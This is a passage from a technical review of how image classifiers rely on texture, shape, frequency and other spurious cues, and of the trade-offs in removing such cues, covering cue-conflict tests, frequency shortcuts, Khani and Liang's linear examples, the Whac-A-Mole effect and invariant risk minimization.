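They had also tried a simpler test with silhouettes and line drawings, which contain almost no texture, and networks did much worse than people. But the researchers relied on the conflict images instead, because silhouettes and line drawings look unlike anything in the training data, which could cause errors by itself.

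### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict test. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of shape, so a network that relied on them was not necessarily relying on texture. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covered more of the image than shape did. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape.

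They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may follow the more prominent of two conflicting cues without needing that cue in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained:

- **Global shape:** cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the squares.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object.
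- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but mostly preserves edges.
- **Colour:** convert the image to greyscale.

The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a list of category names, not icons, and could answer "not clear". The table gives the percentage of normal accuracy that remained.

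| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

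The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this may have been mistaken for a texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Training can reduce this dependence without changing the architecture. With a modern recipe of stronger regularisation, more varied augmentation and a longer schedule, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Better training does not always have this effect, as EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%.

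The comparison between 80% and 28% is uneven. Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter at nearly the same setting left 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape would presumably have lowered accuracy more. The shuffled squares also create false edges, which could lower accuracy separately from the loss of shape.

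The photographs were easy, too. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and the network only had to name a broad category such as "dog". Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many breeds of dog, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Local shape mattered more in 88% of the classes, but the dependence on texture was still substantial, because a filter that removes half the texture reduced accuracy by over a third. In the easier test, people lost almost nothing under the same kind of filter.

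So the experiment refutes the idea that networks use little besides texture, but they still depend on fine detail more than people do. The disagreement is also partly about words, because a patch of fur with an ear in it contains both texture and local shape, and a network that recognises cats from such patches could be said to use either.

### Measuring each cue separately

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found further problems with the conflict images. When 88 people were asked to identify the shapes and textures in them, agreement on the textures was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The published scores therefore depend on restricting the networks to a few categories. Geirhos and colleagues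 had themselves warned that many of the images seemed hard to recognise.

The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A rise in shape bias may mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They score each cue by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank the network gives the correct class among all the classes. For a standard ResNet-50, texture accounted for 0.49 of the combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the original test exaggerated the texture bias.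 But the new test presents each cue on its own, so it measures how well a network can recognise each cue, not which one it would use when both are available.

### Medical and satellite images

Reliance on texture also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets and weakened the same cues. Removing colour did the most harm on most of the medical datasets, though not on the chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. Reducing texture did moderate harm on tissue and blood-cell images but little on photographs of retinas and skin.

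On all five satellite datasets, reducing texture lowered accuracy substantially, while shape mattered less than in ordinary photographs. Many of the classes in these datasets, such as farmland and housing, are repeating patterns without a characteristic outline. Texture may be a core feature of such classes, so a network that relies on it is not necessarily making a mistake.

### Frequency shortcuts

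The frequencies a network relies on also vary with the data. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, study frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class. They first made artificial images from four frequency bands, with one class confined to a single band. Networks learned that class first whether its band was the lowest or the highest, so the order of learning depended on how distinctive the band was.

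They then looked for shortcuts in ImageNet-10, a set of photographs from ten classes.

1. Delete one frequency from the images of a class and measure how much the network's loss rises.
2. Repeat this for every frequency, and select the 5% that raise the loss most.
3. Delete all the other frequencies from the test images of every class.
4. Check how many images of the original class the network still recognises, and how many images of other classes it now assigns to that class.

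If both numbers are high, those frequencies alone can trigger the label, whatever the image shows. With only the zebra frequencies left, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras and labelled 12% of other images as zebras. With only the container-ship frequencies left, it recognised 54% of container ships and gave that label to 19% of other images. Zebra pictures are unusually strong in the middle and high frequencies, presumably because of the stripes. Hummingbird pictures, which the network also learned early, are unusually weak at almost every frequency.

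Shortcuts can also come from shape. After training on stylized images, which are meant to remove texture as a cue, the network had a new shortcut for Siamese cats. From the relevant 5% of frequencies, it recognised 98% of the cats but also labelled 55% of all other images as Siamese cats. A larger network, a ResNet-50, had a weaker shortcut for zebras but a new one for airliners.

#### Do the shortcuts cause failures?

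To connect shortcuts with failure, Wang and colleagues collected paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions of ten related classes. They replaced zebras with horses, which have a similar shape but no stripes, and container ships with fishing vessels, which have a similar texture. The ResNet-18 gave the expected answer for only 3% of the horses but 43% of the fishing vessels, compared with an average of 37%. They argue that the zebra shortcut had kept the network from learning the animal's shape, while the similar ship texture made the network look more robust than it was.

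The horse result is weak evidence for this. The answer counted as correct was "zebra", which is also wrong for a horse, so answering "ox" is hardly a worse mistake. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, largely removed the zebra shortcut, yet the network still answered "zebra" for only 3% of the horses. None of the six networks exceeded 6%, so something other than the shortcut seems to explain most of that failure.

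A later study, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), covered the full ImageNet dataset and found frequency shortcuts, mostly related to texture, in both convolutional networks and transformers. These shortcuts could help models perform well on shifted test sets that kept most of the texture, but they hurt performance on artistic renditions.

### Shape bias in larger models

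Texture bias does not seem to be built into neural networks, since at least one larger model relies mostly on shape. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that one version of their model, ViT-22B, chose the shape in 87% of cue-conflict decisions, compared with 96% for people and 20–30% for most earlier models.

The bias towards shape may grow naturally with scale, or engineers may have known about the test and adjusted their training to do well on it. The published training recipe is evidence against the second explanation. The model learned from about four billion labelled images, and the only alterations listed are cropping and horizontal flipping, with no stylization, blurring or added noise. Researchers fine-tuned it on ImageNet before the test.

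That still does not show which aspect of scale was responsible, because ViT-22B differed from the typical model with 20–30% shape bias in size, architecture and data. Architecture probably accounts for some of the difference, since *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) had already found a higher shape bias in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks. More images do not always raise shape bias. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images without labels, and its shape bias was 21%, the same as the ordinary network's. The effect of size alone is hard to test, because a model with 22 billion parameters would probably overfit a dataset as small as ImageNet.

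Larger models also did better on some natural shifts. With a linear classifier on frozen features, ViT-22B scored 74.3% on ObjectNet, the set of household objects in unusual positions, compared with 71.5% for a model with about four billion parameters. On ImageNet, the two were only a quarter of a point apart. These results do not show that a preference for shape caused the improvement. The fine-tuned version of ViT-22B that scored 87% for shape was not the best of the three fine-tuned versions on a standard set of distorted images.

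The trend towards shape continues in newer kinds of model. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models trained on very large image collections. According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are more biased towards shape than the image networks inside them, and the wording of a prompt can shift the balance. The paper also notes that these models still largely miss abstract shapes formed by the arrangement of objects in a scene. A model that goes by a cat's outline rather than elephant skin may therefore still not perceive shape as humans do.

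### Does the preference predict failure?

If a preference for texture caused failures under shift, networks with a weaker preference should fail less. Earlier studies had often compared networks with different architectures, which can affect both shape bias and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, and many of the correlations between shape bias and robustness disappeared.

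Their results depend on the kind of test:

- **Ordinary photographs.** Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate.
- **ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify.** Only networks with a strong texture bias improved much. The best one had a shape bias of 17%.
- **Sketches, cartoons and stylized images.** Among networks without adversarial training, a higher shape bias went with moderately better accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the usual textures are missing from these images.
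- **Adversarial attacks.** The most robust networks had a shape bias of about 50%, but all of them had gone through adversarial training, so the balance between shape and texture may not be the reason.

They also measured how well each network classified images with only the high frequencies left. Networks with some ability to do this were generally more accurate on every kind of test except adversarial attacks, although the benefit levelled off. Even the best of them recognised only 9% of such images on average, so high frequencies seem useful as a supplement. The ability to classify images with only low frequencies left did not correlate meaningfully with most kinds of robustness, but it did correlate with robustness to adversarial attacks.

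These are correlations, and Gavrikov and Keuper worry that the test sets might share frequency shortcuts with the training data. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern appeared on many different datasets. Their shape scores also come from the cue-conflict images, which have all the faults described above. Kim and colleagues found that adversarial training strongly increased shape preference on these old images but had no significant effect on the new ones. Networks that recognised both shape and texture well on the new test were the most accurate, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs rather than shifted ones.

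Experiments that change the bias directly are more informative. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), training networks first on edge maps, which show only the outlines in an image, raised their shape bias but did not consistently improve their robustness to corruptions such as blur. Training on stylized images raised both shape bias and robustness. The paper suggests that stylization helps because it makes the training data more varied, and that the shape bias is mostly a by-product. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* is consistent with this, since it found no correlation between how much stylization changed an image's texture statistics and how much robustness improved.

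### The third premise, cue by cue

Reliance on backgrounds causes failures in datasets like Waterbirds. Reliance on texture is a plausible cause when the shift removes texture, as in sketches and cartoons. There is little evidence that it causes failures on new photographs of the same objects, and the results on ImageNet-A tend to count against it. In satellite images, removing texture would probably remove much of what defines the classes. Colour is a more plausible cause in medical images, since networks depend on it heavily and stains and cameras differ between hospitals, but removing all colour from an image is a different change from moving to another hospital.

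High frequencies contribute to failures under adversarial attack, though attacks can also use low frequencies and flaws that correspond to no feature. Under most other shifts, networks that can use some high-frequency detail tend to do better. The invisible non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated kept their predictive value on a newly collected test set, so the fact that an attacker can reverse a cue is poor evidence that a natural shift will reverse it.

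## What removal costs

Removing a spurious feature usually lowers accuracy wherever its relation to the label still holds, because the feature carries information that the core features lack. Removal can also lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label completely, and it can make a network more vulnerable to other unstable cues.

### When the stable feature is imperfect

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One robust feature equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

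Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03y, and the sign then matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The robust feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

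Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ on unaltered data has accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p) under this attack, where p is the accuracy of the robust feature. If p is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate falls to at most 76%. More training data would not raise these maximums, because they depend on the task.

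The trade-off disappears if p is 1, since the robust feature then always matches the label. It can also disappear when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images when there were few examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets. They also trained ordinary linear classifiers on digits, using only the pixels that correlated fairly well with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training, and adding less correlated pixels made them more accurate but less robust.

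In the example with 10,000 weak features, removing them lowers accuracy by about five points when nobody attacks. That loss is worth accepting if an attacker is likely, but removal has no benefit under a natural shift that leaves the weak features predictive.

### A cost even with perfect core features

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, study a case where the core features z exactly determine both the label, y = θ*ᵀz, and the spurious feature, s = β*ᵀz. Removing s therefore loses no information about the label. However, there are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, because earlier work suggests that gradient descent tends towards such solutions.

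The example has three core features with true weights [2, 2, 2], and s has weights [1, 2, −2]. The only training example is z = [1, 0, 0], for which y = 2 and s = 1. Without s, the smallest weights that fit the training example are [2, 0, 0], with a sum of squares of 4. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of squares of 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ because s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

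| | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Weight on z₃ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Model with s | 2 | 2 | −2 | 16z₃² |
| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4(z₂ + z₃)² |

If z₂ varies in the test data and z₃ stays at zero, the model with s makes no errors, so removing s hurts. If z₃ varies and z₂ stays at zero, removal cuts the squared error from 16z₃² to 4z₃². A blog post about this work from the Stanford AI Lab gives these two effects the other way round, as does one sentence of the paper. The calculation and the paper's own summary of the example support the version given here. When both features vary, removal helps if E[z₂²] + 2E[z₂z₃] < 3E[z₃²]. (The paper prints the 3 on the wrong term.)

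#### The general condition

The training data reveal how y and s behave only in the directions in which the training examples vary. Let Π be the projection onto those directions. The model gives s the weight

w = β*ᵀΠθ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

Let θ_u and β_u be the parts of θ* and β* in the remaining, unseen directions, and let Σ = E[zzᵀ] on the test data. The weight on s that would minimise the test error is

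c = β_uᵀΣθ_u / β_uᵀΣβ_u.

Khani and Liang's condition means that removing s raises the error exactly when w lies between 0 and 2c. In the example, w is 1. If only z₂ varies, c is also 1, so the model's weight on s is ideal. If only z₃ varies, c is −1, so the weight has the wrong sign and the model would do better without s.

The condition depends on directions that the training data do not cover, so an engineer cannot check it from those data. Balancing the dataset does not guarantee that removing s is harmless. Khani and Liang show that removal can raise the error even if s is independent of the label in both the training and test data, or if the label and s depend on entirely different core features.

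These results assume that s keeps its relation to the core features. If s can vary independently of those features over a wide enough range, the paper proves that the model without s always has the lower worst-case error. The example therefore shows how removing s can increase error when the shift that removal is meant to protect against does not happen.

#### Lipstick and earrings

Khani and Liang found similar effects in a small neural network trained on 1,000 photographs from CelebA to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version of the network also received a label for the spurious feature, whether the person was wearing earrings.

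| Group | Share of people | With earrings label | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the earrings label lowered average accuracy by one percentage point but raised accuracy on the worst group by almost 26 points, so someone who cares about the worst group would remove it. Accuracy fell for people who fitted the stereotype. If the label took its most misleading value for each person, the average accuracy of the network that uses the label would fall to 66.7%.

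How much removal hurts also depends on the amount of data. In another experiment, the label was one handwritten digit and the spurious feature was a second digit beside it. The gap between the networks with and without the second digit's label shrank as the training set grew. This fits the theory, because more examples leave fewer unseen directions.

#### Self-training

Khani and Liang's remedy uses unlabelled data to recover the lost accuracy.

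1. Train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled examples.
2. Use this model to label a large number of unlabelled examples. For CelebA there were 50,000.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on both sets.

In the linear example, given enough unlabelled data, the new model learns the weights [2, 2, −2] on the core features. It makes the same predictions as the model that uses s, including the errors on z₃, but changing s alone no longer affects its predictions. On CelebA, self-training recovered most of the lost point of average accuracy and kept nearly all the improvement on the worst group.

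Self-training worked less well on a dataset of toxic comments, where the spurious features were words for social groups, such as "gay". Hiding these words lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, and self-training raised it to 89.6%. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because whether a comment is toxic can depend on which group it mentions. Khani and Liang also found that some labels were biased, and a model can predict biased labels better if it sees the words.

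### Noise against fog

Making an image network less dependent on fine detail can make it more robust to one kind of corruption and less robust to another. Yin and colleagues investigated this by mapping a network's sensitivity to each frequency. They added a single striped wave of fixed strength to the test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every wave. They plotted the error rates as a heat map, a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

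A network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

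Relative to an image's natural content, noise and blur mostly affect the high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the low ones, so the heat maps suggest which corruptions each network should handle well. The table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity. Shot noise resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
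|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 points but lowered accuracy on reduced contrast by 25. The low-pass filter only removes high-frequency information, and it produced a similar pattern, which is strong evidence that losing this information is responsible. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. That drop is not typical, since their own adversarially trained network lost only five points on contrast over all severities.

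Removing low frequencies can have the opposite effect. On ImageNet, a high-pass filter raised accuracy on foggy images from 57% to 65% and on low-contrast images from 44% to 49%, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about one point. But it made the network worse at handling noise and blur. An engineer who wants to filter images therefore has to know which corruptions to expect.

#### Training on fog-like noise

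Training with high-frequency noise can protect against high-frequency corruptions, but training with low-frequency noise made a network worse at recognising objects in fog, which is a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each frequency, then trained the network on random noise with the same strength at each one. Accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the thickest.

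The network did become less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore because they carry most of the content of natural images. The noise may also have imitated fog poorly, since it matched fog's average strength at each frequency but not how fog changes a particular image.

#### Varied augmentation and paired experts

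Yin and colleagues had more success with AutoAugment, which alters training images with a varied mixture of transformations. Earlier researchers had tuned the mixture for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast changes so that the network would not train on the corruptions in the test. AutoAugment still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, and on unaltered images too. The trade-off between noise and fog is therefore avoidable, although the heat map for AutoAugment still has frequencies at which the network is more fragile than an ordinary one.

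Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, accept that a single network may have to specialise, and average the predictions of two. They train one on images with added noise and blur, which makes it robust to high-frequency corruptions. It also has a penalty on differences between neighbouring activations in its first layer,

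Σ |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}|,

so that fine patterns disturb the later layers less. They train the other network on images with altered contrast. This improved its accuracy on fog, frost and brightness changes without increasing its errors on unaltered images. Low-frequency augmentation can therefore work if it resembles a real change in the picture more closely than random noise does.

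On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the high-frequency expert alone misclassified 16.0% of unaltered images. The pair of experts misclassified 11.7%, about the same as a single network without either specialisation. On corrupted images, the pair's error was 25.9%, compared with 39.1% for an ensemble of two ordinary networks trained with varied augmentation.

Most of that improvement does not come from specialisation. When Saikia and colleagues trained both members on noise, blur and contrast changes together, the error on corrupted images was 29.0%. Splitting those changes between the two members lowered it only to 28.4%, and the smoothness penalty accounts for the rest. On photographs of traffic in real fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, the full method had an average error of 14.5%, compared with 16.2% for an ordinary pair. On ObjectNet, where the objects' positions and surroundings change,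 it gained only 1.5 points.

### Removing one cue can expose another

In Khani and Liang's linear model, removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. The true weights are again [2, 2, 2], and the only training example is z = [1, 0, 0]. There are now two spurious features, s₁ with weights [1, −3, 0] and s₂ with weights [1, 0, −3], and both equal 1 on the training example.

A model that can use all the features splits the required total of 2 equally among z₁, s₁ and s₂, giving each a weight of 2/3. In terms of the core features, its weights are [2, −2, −2]. Without s₂, the model splits the total between z₁ and s₁, so the weight on s₁ rises from 2/3 to 1. In terms of the core features, the weights become [2, −3, 0]. The error on z₃ shrinks, but the error on z₂ grows, and any change in s₁ now affects the predictions more.

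The effect was small on CelebA. Khani and Liang gave the lipstick network labels for both hair colour and earrings, then removed the hair colour labels. Accuracy on people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The average loss from the most misleading earrings labels rose from about 15 points to 17.

#### The Whac-A-Mole effect

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) documented the same problem in image classifiers and named it after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives when it happens in a simple model where cues are independent within each class. In this model, a classifier can become more vulnerable to a cue without giving it more weight.

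Suppose a bird's bill points to the right class in 80% of training images, while the background and a watermark each do so in 90%. Logistic regression adds up the cues' log-odds, which are 1.39 for the bill and 2.20 for each of the others. On an image where only the watermark is misleading, the score for the right class is 1.39 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 1.39, so the classifier is right. If an engineer then randomises the backgrounds in the training data, as AutoBackSwap does, the weight on the background falls to zero. The score for the same image becomes 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, and the classifier is wrong because the background no longer cancels out the watermark.

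In the worst case, where the background and watermark both mislead, the score still rises from −3.01 to −0.81. Alavi proves that in this model, randomising more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy. Removing a cue makes the classifier wrong on a group it previously got right exactly when that group's score was positive but no larger than the cue's log-odds. The engineer need not remove every cue, because the classifier is right on every group once the core feature's log-odds exceed the summed log-odds of the remaining spurious cues.

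Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a spurious watermark as well as a spurious background. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

| Cues randomised in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | | 93.4% |
| Watermark | | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | | | 98.2% |

Removing either cue made the network four to six points less accurate when the other cue was misleading, but accuracy on the worst group rose by at least 19 points. The loss can be much larger when the core feature is weak. In an experiment with small pictures of cats and dogs, Alavi added eight artificial cues and randomised four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

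Such losses are easy to miss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that evaluations mostly check whether a model avoids a known shortcut, rather than whether it has switched to an unknown one. Alavi tested Just Train Twice, a method that reweights the training examples, on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object are spurious. The method closed the accuracy gap due to backgrounds but widened the one due to objects to 16.4 points. It would have looked completely successful if only backgrounds had been tested. Despite the wider object gap, worst-group accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ordinary training.

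#### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training can shift a network's reliance from non-robust cues to backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues found. For a linear model with weights θ and normally distributed data, they show that the adversarial loss equals

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack, ε is the attacker's limit, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. A single weight of 2 has a length of 2, but two weights of 1 have a length of only 1.41. The model can therefore reduce the damage from an attack by moving some weight from a core feature to a spurious one that correlates with it. The same arithmetic made the spurious feature attractive in Khani and Liang's example.

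If the limit applies to each feature separately, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 2 in both cases, so splitting the weight doesn't help by itself.

Experiments with real networks broadly support this. Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, to compare accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class and from random classes. Relative to accuracy with matching backgrounds, random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7% and that of one network given strong adversarial training by 18.9%. The gap was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length, but for only five of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. On Waterbirds, the counts were ten and six.

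The 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues may help explain the mixed results for the limit per pixel value. In their model, the effect of perturbing the training data depends on both how biased the data is and how clearly each feature separates the classes. When the bias is strong, perturbation lowers accuracy on balanced test data if the spurious feature separates the classes better, but can raise it if the core feature does. This separation is hard to measure in photographs, so an engineer could not easily predict which case applies.

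A spurious cue can protect a network against adversarial attacks. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that predicted the class. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. Removing the cue would make the network less robust to attacks but more robust to a change in the tint.

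### Matching representations when class proportions differ

Domain-adversarial training removes from the representation whatever distinguishes one environment from another. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves that this makes some errors unavoidable if a class is more common in one environment than in the other.

If a representation has the same distribution at two hospitals, any classifier that uses it will predict a disease equally often at both, so it can't be perfect at both when the disease is more common at one. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease at the first hospital and 50% at the second. A classifier that predicts the disease in 10% of patients must miss at least 40 cases per 100 patients at the second hospital, and one that predicts it in 50% must raise at least 40 false alarms per 100 patients at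 the first. Whatever share of patients the classifier labels as having the disease, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 40 percentage points.

The theorem also covers representations that match only in part:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]².

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and target environments. The first distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two label distributions, and the second is the same measure between the two distributions of the representation. The bound applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. Better matching shrinks the second distance and so raises the minimum error. For the two hospitals with perfectly matched representations, the formula gives a minimum of only about 7 percentage points, so it can greatly understate the damage.

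Matching can fail even if the classes are equally common, as it does with colour in Colored MNIST. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, it also makes accurate classification in both environments impossible. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1.5. The rule "class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input correctly in both environments. Suppose the representation adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match, but the upper half is class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. For any classifier that uses this representation, the source and target error rates add up to 100%, although the formula gives a lower bound of zero.

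Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images with different class proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source's training data kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in other ways that could have caused it.

A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), considers matching the representation separately within each class, which the theorem does not rule out. Sick patients would then have similar representations at both hospitals, as would healthy ones, but the overall distributions could differ. Matching within classes requires labels from the new hospital or good estimates of them.

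## Can the right cues be identified in advance?

Removing a cue helps only if that cue is going to fail, and engineers have to choose which cue to remove before they see the failure. Yet *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that papers typically call a correlation spurious when it does not hold at test time, which is after engineers have had to choose.

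Data from a single training distribution cannot show which feature is the core one. Suppose an engineer pools the two training environments of Colored MNIST, so that shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%. The labels might record the digit's shape with 25% errors, and someone then chose colours that match the recorded label 85% of the time. Or the labels might record the colour with 15% errors, and someone then chose digits that match the recorded label 75% of the time. Both processes produce the same images with the same labels in the same proportions. Shape is the core feature in the first process and colour in the second, and no algorithm can determine from these data alone which process produced them.

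The missing information has to come from several environments, labels for the cue, an assumption about causes, a person's judgment, or data from the new environment.

### How many environments are enough?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) compares environments to look for a representation with the same best classifier in all of them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments it needs. In their model, each example has core features, whose relation to the label y is fixed, and d_e spurious features. The spurious features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e, where μ_e is a list of d_e numbers that differs between environments. Their analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so a shortage of examples cannot cause any failure of IRM.

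For linear representations, whether IRM excludes spurious features depends on the number of training environments. With more than d_e environments, every useful solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, barring exceptional coincidences. With d_e or fewer, some solution uses spurious features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the best predictor based on core features alone. Because IRM minimises training error, it selects such a solution over the core-feature predictor.

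A small example shows how this happens. Suppose images have two spurious features, a tint and a watermark, each with variance 1.

| Environment | Mean of tint | Mean of watermark | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 2y | y | 3y |
| Second training environment | y | 2y | 3y |
| New environment | −2y | −y | −3y |

Each cue's relation to the label varies between the two training environments, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier that uses only the sum is right about 98% of the time in training, while one that uses only a core feature with mean y and variance 1 is right 84% of the time. In the new environment, the classifier that uses the sum is right about 2% of the time. A third training environment in which both cues had mean 2y would reveal the problem, because no weighted sum of the cues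 has the same relation to the label in all three.

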